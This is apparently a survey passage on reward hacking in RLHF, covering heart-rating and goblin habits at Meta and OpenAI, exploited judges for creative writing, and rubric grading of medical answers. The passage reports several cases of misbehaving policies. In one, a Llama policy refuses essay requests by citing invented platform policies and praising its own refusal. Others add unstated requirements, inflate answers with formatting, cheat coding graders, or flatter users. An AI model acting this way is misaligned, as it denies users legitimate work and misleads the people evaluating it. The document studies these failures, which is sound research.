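Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one, and the policies trained on hearts learned to say goodbye. In one conversation, the version with the highest weight on hearts answered several turns of gibberish by wishing the user well and saying goodbye each time. Both heart-trained versions also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

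An A/B test on hearts alone would have selected the version that behaved worst. The reward model had also passed a seemingly demanding check. Across ten earlier models, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, but Meta had not directly optimized any of those models for hearts. Even in the last row of the table, the reward model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, but hearts are a poor measure of a good answer.

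Thumbs ratings may be especially prone to rewarding agreement, because the person who rates the answer also wrote the question. Someone who asks a question based on a mistaken belief may prefer the answer that confirms it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, for this reason, ratings by the person who wrote the prompt produce more sycophantic models than ratings by independent people, but they did not test this.

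### How goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and the company searched ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

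Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

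The prompt asks for whimsy, which alone might explain some of this. But mentions of goblins had been increasing from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same task.

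This explains the goblins in Nerdy conversations, but a third of the mentions came from elsewhere, and OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt. One explanation is direct transfer. All the personalities share one set of weights, so an update that makes a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others. OpenAI found that mentions grew during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. For example, if the rate had tripled from 3% to 9% with the prompt, it would also have roughly tripled without it, perhaps from 0.04% to 0.12%. This is good evidence of transfer, though another part of the training could have raised both rates. OpenAI does not report a run without the Nerdy reward that would rule this out.

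The habit can also spread through supervised fine-tuning, in which developers often train models on example answers written by other models. OpenAI describes a loop that starts when the reward favors playful answers, some of which mention goblins. The policy then mentions goblins more often, and some of its answers become fine-tuning examples. A model trained on them becomes more likely to use the word, even if no reward favors it any longer. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

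Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied the spread of goblins under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned small open models on answers that mentioned goblins, always under the same persona prompt. Goblins then appeared in 64% of answers under that prompt but in only 0.4% under other prompts. When a model was first trained on goblin answers with no persona prompt, goblins became part of its default behavior and appeared in 46% of answers under other prompts. Persona training then strengthened the habit outside the persona too, raising that figure to 68%.

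Reused outputs could have put goblins into ChatGPT's default behavior in this way. But the experiment used fine-tuning on examples, while the Nerdy reward acted through reinforcement learning, which may spread habits more readily. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model on coding problems with a grader it could cheat. The model trained under a prompt describing an expert programmer and learned to cheat on about 50% of problems. It also cheated on 54% under a prompt that told it not to, even though none of its outputs had been reused.

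OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 fell. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It launched without a Nerdy personality and still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

For Codex, OpenAI therefore added an instruction never to mention goblins or several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* recounts that outsiders could read this instruction on GitHub before OpenAI had explained it. Such an instruction can suppress a habit, but it doesn't change the model's weights. On May 5, TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) described a long ChatGPT conversation about a presentation that included a "filesystem goblin" and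 a "spreadsheet goblin".

### Comparing scores with and without a feature

OpenAI's comparison works for any feature that a program or a judge can detect. A developer collects many answers to the same task, separates those with the feature from those without it, and compares the two average scores:

$$\Delta = \text{average score with the feature} - \text{average score without it}.$$

Repeating this comparison over many tasks shows whether the value model tends to give higher scores to answers with the feature. Comparing answers to the same task matters because goblins belong in answers to some tasks, such as those about fantasy games, and scores on those tasks may be high or low for unrelated reasons.

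Shapira and colleagues prove that this gap predicts what light optimization will do. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that have the feature, and $s$ the strength of optimization, defined as 1 divided by the weight of the KL penalty. For small $s$, the share changes by about

$$s\,p\,(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

With $p$ = 1%, $\Delta$ = 0.1 and $s$ = 1, the share rises from 1% to about 1.1%. The approximation is inaccurate at $s$ = 10, but if all answers within each group score the same, the exact share is 2.7%. Under strong optimization, a few answers with extreme scores can outweigh the averages and reverse the direction of the change.

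The team tested the prediction on flattery. They took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As n increased, best-of-n selected agreeing replies more often on those questions and less often on the rest. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found significant sycophancy in all five reward models it examined, although the four newer ones did much better than the oldest. OpenAI's 2025 accounts do not mention such a test of the thumbs signal.

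The published goblin result is hard to assess because OpenAI gave neither the number of datasets nor the size of the score gaps. The 76.2% figure could mean 16 datasets out of 21 or 160 out of 210. If goblins made no difference to the score, 16 or more out of 21 would still occur about once in 75 tries, but 160 or more out of 210 would almost never occur.

The comparison also can't show which feature of an answer raised its score. Answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways, and OpenAI had designed the reward to favor playfulness. Identifying the feature matters for repairing the value model, but not for predicting whether goblins will spread, because training reinforces the whole answer.

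In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolate the effect of a single feature on an answer's score. A language model rewrites an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrites that version to remove it, so both versions carry any side effects of rewriting. The team compares the two scores and asks people which version they prefer. Commercial language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. To test whether goblins raise an answer's score, a developer could replace each one with an equally playful metaphor and see whether the score drops.

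Both methods require someone to suspect the feature first. Flattery is an obvious candidate, but few people would have thought to test for goblins before users and staff noticed them.

### Different faults and different repairs

Thumbs ratings capture what users like in the moment, so even a value model that predicts them perfectly will reward flattery if users enjoy it. In response, OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the metrics look good.

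Writing down a rule against sycophancy may not stop a reward model from favoring it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma used Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, to choose between answers. A reward model fitted to those choices still gave positive weight to sycophancy. Adding a penalty for sycophancy made the trained models' ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

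OpenAI wanted playful answers, and metaphors about goblins and other creatures happened to score well. This looks like causal Goodhart, in which a feature that often accompanies quality is rewarded in its own right. But OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward signal came from a trained reward model or a prompted judge, so the error could have come from preference pairs full of goblins, the wording of the judge's prompt, or the judge's existing bias toward such metaphors.

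OpenAI could undo much of the damage from the flattery update in a day by restoring an older model. Goblins had already entered the data for the next model, so removing the reward was not enough. Zhao and colleagues propose limiting the spread during training with a KL penalty that applies only to the model's answers under its default prompt. They tested it on a 4-billion-parameter model trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The penalty reduced the share of answers mentioning goblins under other prompts from 39% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed at around 60%.

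## Creative writing: training against judges that reason

When many readers vote on stories, some stories reliably win, even though any two readers may disagree. A value model can learn part of that pattern, and researchers have built several such models for fiction since 2025. These models predict readers' choices with modest accuracy, and experiments on training against language-model judges show that accuracy poorly predicts what a policy will learn to write.

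### How well value models predict taste in fiction

For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) took data from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. Two stories written for the same prompt form a pair, and the one with more votes counts as better. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so the team kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later and still had a clear lead. The winners were also longer in 65% of these pairs, so the team discarded pairs until length favored neither side. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. Discarding the data was justified, because a small reward model trained on 1.03 million pairs without the length correction leveled off at 70% accuracy and strongly preferred the longer story.

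The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the Reddit readers on 73% of the test pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on LitBench reached 78%, as did a trained judge that only named the better story. Judges trained to write out their reasons first reached 72%. Their example reasons came from GPT-4.1, which itself agreed with readers on only 70% of the test pairs, so the judges may have picked up some of its preferences.

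A more demanding test used new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowdworkers compared the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. They preferred the higher-scored story 56.4% of the time, a small margin for the two extremes of 64 stories. One reason may be that stories by the same AI models differ less than stories by different Reddit users. But the reward model also did poorly on five other sets of writing comparisons, made up mostly of AI-written text and edited drafts. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them, where guessing gives 50%, and 67% on the fifth. A policy in training produces AI-written text, so these results are more relevant to training than the 78%.

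Some newer value models score slightly higher. *UniCreative* (2026) trained a writing policy with a model that compares two texts, and reports that this model scores 80.7% on a benchmark where Claude 3.7 Sonnet again gets 73.1%. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a judge at Alibaba partly from the choices of professional screenwriters. It agreed with such experts on 68% of 500 test pairs. To teach it to reason, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro explain which text it preferred in more than 4,000 pairs, showing it each pair in both orders. Gemini agreed with the screenwriter in both orders on only about 1,400 pairs.

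These models may partly be detecting plain mistakes. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, excluding texts with grammatical or factual errors and pairs with large differences in length. On these pairs, four conventional reward models averaged 52.7% and 14 general-purpose judges averaged 53.9%. The paper also reports 81.8% for reward models that reason before choosing, but this is a single model's result in English. Two others from the same series scored between 50% and 63%. General-purpose reasoning models had no advantage, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English.

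*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick the best of four stories. GPT-4o was right 66.3% of the time, and a specialized 8-billion-parameter model 75.0%. Four of the eight public reward models tested did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Existing models were especially inaccurate when a person had written the preferred story and AI had written the others, so training against them could push a policy away from human writing. But the benchmark is itself biased toward models, because a panel of four language models proposed most of the preferred stories and people then checked them.

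| Test | Guessing | Best general-purpose judge | Best specialized value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues, Reddit votes | 50% | 73% | 78% |
| Ying and colleagues, English pairs | 50% | 69% | 82% |
| Xia and colleagues, one story of four | 25% | 66% | 75% |

Value models do better when the standard is explicit. In *From Coarse to Fine* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter reward model came close to human annotators on three measures of how well a text meets its stated requirements. Taste is harder to learn, and all of these models make many errors that a policy trained against them can exploit.

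### Training on a judge's reasoning

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale ran the most detailed study of how policies exploit such errors. Their experiment copies the 2022 design. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. It graded, on a scale from 0 to 9, about 164,000 answers to general instructions. The team then trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict those grades.

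The non-reasoning judges learned to give a grade immediately. The reasoning judges also learned to reproduce the thinking that gpt-oss-120b had written before each grade, a method called distillation. A round of reinforcement learning then mainly reduced the share of garbled output, from 5–10% to under 1%. Reasoning takes a lot of compute, so these judges had at most 8 billion parameters.

Each judge then supplied the reward for training three small policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The training prompts were general instructions. Creative writing was tested only afterward, as one part of a public benchmark.

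Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge ended up severely exploiting it. Most eventually earned the maximum grade of 9 from their own judge while their reference scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and let reference scores peak higher first, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it, and neither did adding a KL penalty.

Policies trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters also earned nearly perfect grades from their own judges, but this time the reference scores rose too. By the standard of the 2022 experiment, this was a success. Progress was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then became much faster. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, was the exception. Its policies reached a higher peak than those of the non-reasoning judge of the same size, but then also declined.

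### What the high scores rewarded

When the researchers read the answers, they found that the Llama policy had stopped doing the tasks. Asked for a short essay on personal habits, it refused on the grounds that a platform policy prohibited such writing. It then added text suggesting that the answer had ended, followed by a favorable assessment of its own refusal and a made-up policy that banned exactly what the user had requested. The more than 100 answers that the team inspected consistently followed this pattern.

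The reference judge gave these answers high grades. It appears to have treated the invented rules as real and the praise as an independent assessment. The team had already added safeguards against manipulation to the judge's instructions because policies in preliminary runs had used similar tricks. They rewrote the instructions several more times to target this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

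The same Llama policy also scored 89.6% on the creative writing set of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. o3 scored 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, and it compared pairs of answers, whereas the reference judge had graded answers one at a time. The exploit therefore did not depend on one judge or one grading format.

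The policy scored 39.1% on the benchmark's set of hard prompts, behind several models that it had beaten at creative writing. This score is not directly comparable to its creative writing score, because each set has its own baseline model. But the drop in rank would make sense if a refusal is harder to pass off as a good answer when the question has a checkable solution. The policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

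The 2022 design could not rule out this failure, because a reference model can't detect errors it shares with the proxy. Liu and colleagues found the problem by reading the answers. They did not have people rate the policies from earlier in training, so it is unclear whether the slow improvement over the first several hundred steps came from better answers or from early versions of the trick.

### Similar agreement and opposite results

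The researchers changed one feature of the judges at a time and checked both their agreement with the reference judge and the policies they produced. They measured agreement by Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two judges' grades for the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference if grades were matched up at random. If $D_o$ is 1 and $D_e$ is 10, alpha is 0.90, or 90 on the paper's scale of 100. The fixed test set had 738 examples.

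| Trained judge | Agreement | Reference score of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.82 | Collapsed |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning, high effort | 89.34 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning, high effort | 85.94 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 85.99 | Higher than with low effort, lower on average than with high effort |
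| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.88 | Fell more severely than with medium effort |
| 8B, reasoning, without distillation | 85.99 | Fell after early gains |
| 4B, reasoning, without distillation | 85.10 | Fell after early gains |

For each prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric, which the judge was given both during its own training and while it graded the policy. The rubrics raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the reference judge from 41.73 to 60.90, and a trained one's from 87.82 to 89.72. Policies still exploited the trained judge, although it agreed with the reference judge about as closely as the best reasoning judge did (89.34). The reference judge rated the policies trained with that reasoning judge highly.

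That comparison involves judges of different sizes and kinds. A cleaner comparison is between two reasoning judges, a 4-billion-parameter one trained by distillation and an 8-billion-parameter one trained without it. Their agreement was almost identical, at 85.94 and 85.99, but training against the smaller judge produced high reference scores, while training against the larger one ended in exploitation.

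Effort is how much a judge thinks before grading, which averaged 43 tokens (short pieces of text) at the low setting, 200 at medium and 982 at high. Longer thinking went with better agreement and higher reference scores. But the low-effort judge was also trained on fewer examples, about 125,000 compared with 164,000, so thinking length may not explain the whole difference.

The effect of distillation has two plausible explanations. The first is that a judge trained to imitate the reference judge's reasoning may share its errors, so an exploit that works on the copy also works on the original. A judge trained only on grades makes more errors of its own, and a policy that exploits those will lose reference score. The second is that a good reasoning judge may block the easy tricks and leave only those that work on strong judges in general. The success against GPT-4.1 fits the second explanation,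 while the failure of the undistilled reasoning judges fits the first, since they reasoned too. Both could be true, and under either one a policy can get a high reference score with bad writing.

The experiment also included judges that compare two answers directly. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so training took roughly six times as long. A non-reasoning judge matched the reference judge's choice in 90.0% of test pairs and led to severe exploitation. A reasoning judge matched it in 94.8%, and the resulting Llama policy scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing set and 86.2% on the hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. The policy achieved these scores partly by adding requirements that the user had never stated and that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as real, which put the competing answer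 at a disadvantage.

### Why fixed tests miss the exploits

The test answers in the Meta and Yale experiment came from a pool of ordinary language models, so they probably included few if any refusals backed by invented rules. A judge could therefore badly overrate such refusals and still score 89. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this problem with math problems, where the judge compares an answer with a known solution. For each kind of worthless answer, they multiplied how often the starting policy wrote it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs that ended in exploitation, the policy first exploited the kind of answer with the highest product.

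A judge's overall accuracy, by contrast, did not predict exploitation. In the experiment, fine-tuning raised one judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but on hard problems policies exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs and the original in one of three. The fine-tuned judge made fewer errors on ordinary answers but accepted some kinds of worthless answer much more often. Lyu and colleagues had to plant such answers in the policies' earlier training, because policies without that training almost never produced them. The result therefore shows which weakness a policy is likely to find first when several are within reach, but not how often exploitation would arise without planting.

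A judge can also fail by scoring every answer too highly. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge was accurate on a fixed set of answers, but late in training it gave nearly the same high score to every answer in a group, which left GRPO little to learn from. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge preserved more of the differences between answers and produced the best policy. This diagnosis rests on only eight groups of answers per judge. *QUBRIC* (2026) found that judges with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters and a leading commercial model produced comparable policies when all used the same rubrics, so a larger judge does not reliably produce a better policy.

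### A formatting style that passed for knowledge

A smaller case shows that a judge can be misled even when it has the correct answer. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs that combined four models with four mixtures of rewards. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter model was trained to answer factual questions, and GPT-4o graded each answer against the correct one. On a separate set of questions used to monitor progress, which GPT-4o also graded, the share of answers marked correct stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then jumped to about 95%.

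The model had not learned more facts. In a sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. About 85% of those marked correct lacked it. Su does not explain why this sample scored lower than the 95% peak, but both scores are far higher than the model's knowledge could justify. The model's answers had become longer, with headings, bold text, bullet points and sections of supposed context. Five repeated gradings of the same answers gave between 32% and 34%, so random variation in grading does not explain the inflated scores.

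To test whether formatting was responsible, the researchers had GPT-4o restructure the answers of several models without changing their content, then grade them again. The untrained model's score on the separate questions rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The exploiting model gained 10 points on those questions but lost 4 on questions of the type used in training. When a stronger model did the reformatting, the other models gained more and the exploiting model lost slightly.

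This is good evidence that presentation affects the grades, but the size of the effect is uncertain because a strong model asked to tidy a wrong answer may also correct it. Su does not report whether the reformatted answers contained the reference answer more often. The researchers later replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line version and did not see the problem again. But the problem had occurred in only one of the 16 original runs, so its absence from later runs is weak evidence that the shorter prompt is safe.

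Policies also exploit judges in writing tasks. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes policies trained to write a person's next turn in a conversation, with a 3-billion-parameter model as judge. The policies wrote implausibly long turns, repeated earlier turns word for word and offered several alternative replies in parentheses. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these exploits but led to others. A much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was harder to exploit, but using it throughout training would have been too expensive.

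### A story model that readers preferred

Training against a judge does not always end badly. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write stories, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The judge's rubric awards points for six broad qualities, such as character depth and narrative arc, and deducts them for ten kinds of fault, such as clichés, over-explanation and poor dialogue. Each GRPO group also included one human-written story. It usually scored higher than the model's own stories, so training made the model more likely to write text like it.

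Two annotators scored 60 texts by the trained model and two others, one at a time and without knowing which model wrote each. The team then compared the scores, and the trained model beat its starting version 67.5% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, with a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 80%. The study is small, and some of its prompts asked for reports instead of stories, but it provides evidence from human readers, which the Meta and Yale experiment lacks.

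The story model achieved this gain with much less optimization than Liu and colleagues used. It trained for 160 steps, with eight prompts per step and five new stories per prompt, or about 6,400 stories in total. Liu and colleagues' longest runs used more than a million answers, and their policies' reference scores did not rise sharply until at least 700 steps. The story model may have stopped training well before it could learn anything comparable. Its reward also included separate penalties for repetition, empty answers and the wrong length.

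The judge's preferences still affected the results. Early on, short stories earned inflated scores because they gave the judge fewer sentences to fault, so the team scaled the reward by length. Gemini 3 Flash also rated the trained model more highly than people did. On one set of prompts, the ratings from its comparisons implied that the trained model had a win rate of about 68% against a 27-billion-parameter model. Human raters found the two almost equal on a different set of prompts, with a win rate of 51.2%.

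Models trained toward the rubric's positive qualities had also produced overwritten prose, so the team added a deduction for it. The annotators still found the final model's language heavy, full of jargon and sometimes "try hard".

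## Medical and science answers scored by rubric

Doctors can usually list what a sound medical answer has to contain, and a rubric turns that list into a score. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) expected rubrics to work better than reward models fitted to preferences, which tend to pick up on length, formatting and annotators' biases. A criterion that requires a dose gives no credit for a confident tone. Checking for a dose also takes less skill than grading a whole answer.

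In early work, the team at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on health conversations from HealthBench, a public benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini judged the model's answers during training, and the team then tested the model on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations. The model scored 23.9% when the judge had given each training answer an overall mark from 1 to 10, and 35.9% when the judge had also seen a rubric for each prompt. The improvement is encouraging, but HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, so a model that had only learned to satisfy rubrics would do well on it too.

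### How marks become a reward

The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

A rubric item with a negative weight describes a fault, such as an invented statistic, and an answer earns those points by avoiding the fault. The reward is always between 0 and 1.

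One question in the Scale AI training data asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The table uses three of the question's seven rubric criteria. Suppose answer A calls the acidosis severe and advises correcting only part of it at first, but gives no reason or dose. Answer B gives the right dose and nothing else.

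| Criterion | Weight | A, strict judge | A, lenient judge | B, either judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains that doctors correct only part of the acidosis at first, to avoid the dangers of overcorrection | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 2/11 = 0.18 | 6/11 = 0.55 | 5/11 = 0.45 |

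The second criterion has two parts, and the lenient judge gives full credit to an answer that meets only one. That credit triples A's reward and puts it ahead of B. If the policy wrote both answers in the same GRPO group, training would favor A, which doesn't give a dose.

### Training against a weak and a strong grader

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, measured how often a policy earns credit of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they trained once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same answers against the same rubrics. Unlike an ensemble, the panel did not supply rewards during training.

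Every 25 training steps, the team looked for criteria that the grader now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria, counted by weight, that all three panel members reject. If a policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member accepts it.

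| Subject | Grader | Agreement with panel majority before training | Share of all marks that gave undue credit | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

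The weak grader's rate was high from the start because the untrained model met few criteria. The panel gave that model only about 25% of the available points in medicine, so undue credit on 10% of all marks was a large part of the total. The rise from 39% to 65% is better evidence of exploitation than the starting level. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

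The policies improved at first. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the grader's score kept rising. HealthBench scores followed a similar pattern with the weak grader, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and falling back to 0.277 by step 450, a loss of about a fifth of the gain. With the strong grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

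A comparison with human experts makes the gap between the graders look much smaller. The team measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights "met" and "not met" marks equally and has a maximum of 100. The strong grader scored about 80 in both subjects, the same as the panel members, and the weak grader scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Yet the weak grader gave roughly seven times as many undue credits during training. The experts had marked answers by older GPT-4 models, which nobody had optimized against either grader. The judges of creative writing also differed little on a fixed test but greatly under training.

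Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the grader gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each, and the team sorted the descriptions into three types:

- In 36.0% of cases, the grader accepted part of a criterion with several requirements, as in the bicarbonate example.
- In 34.6%, it treated something unstated as if the answer had said it. An answer might recommend a treatment without the explanation that the criterion demanded.
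- In 29.4%, it accepted something only loosely related to the criterion, such as a neighboring concept or a passage on the right topic that never made the required claim.

The proportions were nearly the same for both graders, in both subjects and throughout training. The team concludes that these are weaknesses of rubric grading in general, not of one model. But some of the similarity may come from the method, because the team told GPT-5.4 to describe only the logical structure of each failure, not its content. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tries to reduce such errors by using programs to check whatever criteria they can and showing the judge only what it needs to check the rest.

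### Detecting a stall without a panel

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the policy found each answer with the rubric in view and without it. The self-internalization gap is the average difference per token:

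$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log p(\text{token without rubric}) - \log p(\text{token with rubric})\big].$$

If a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is log(0.40/0.50), or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11. A gap near zero means that the policy writes much the same answers without the rubric as with it.

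Those assisted answers are a good target. Even the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score that the policy trained with the weak grader reached without seeing it. During training, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 in each of the four runs. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, because two quantities that both rise for much of a run will correlate anyway. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the weak grader's score peaked only at or near the end.

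The practical benefit was modest in these runs. For the three sizes of medical policy trained with the weak grader, stopping at the gap's peak lowered the panel score by at most 0.13 points out of 100, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the grader's own peak. The gap also uses the rubric as its standard, so it can't reveal that the rubric lacks something important.

### What the rubric left out

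Mahmoud and colleagues found that the rubrics lacked something important. They had the panel of three models compare answers to 500 prompts from the starting model and the medical policy trained with the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. This suggests that the problem was in the rubric rather than the grader.

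Without the rubric, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, made up 90.2% of the rubrics' total weight. Criteria about avoiding errors or other unwanted content made up 8.6%. During training, the share of "include" criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Advice to see a doctor and similar disclaimers gained most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Average answer length nearly tripled, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

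The imbalance is hard to correct because a rubric's author can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it could be misleading, bloated or subtly wrong. Gunjal and colleagues ran into the same problem a year earlier. When they removed the criteria describing pitfalls from their machine-written rubrics, the trained policy's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggested that these criteria were too generic to penalize real mistakes.

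### Doubts about the judges without a rubric

The reversal counts as a failure only if the judges without a rubric are right, and they may have biases too. They had instructions to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Their scale for factual correctness also used the number of false claims rather than the share. An answer with one or two false claims earned a 5, and one with three or four earned a 3. An answer with 30 claims would therefore score lower than one with 10, even if one claim in ten was false in both. In the medical run, answers that met more "include" criteria contained more false claims, but the share of false claims hardly changed.

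On the other hand, all three language-model judges, each from a different company, favored the shorter answers, though such judges usually favor longer ones. A patient may also be better served by three claims with no errors than by thirty claims with three errors. But Mahmoud and colleagues did not have doctors compare the two models' answers.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides a second test, using physician-written criteria held out from training. These criteria cover whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained on other medical rubrics improved from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the held-out physician criteria. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed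 both physician criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in a long text. Here too, a language model graded the answers, but its agreement with physicians (0.62) was close to their agreement with one another (0.65).

In the same paper, two judges also compared answers without a rubric. The percentages cover only the pairs in which a judge picked the same clear winner in both orders.

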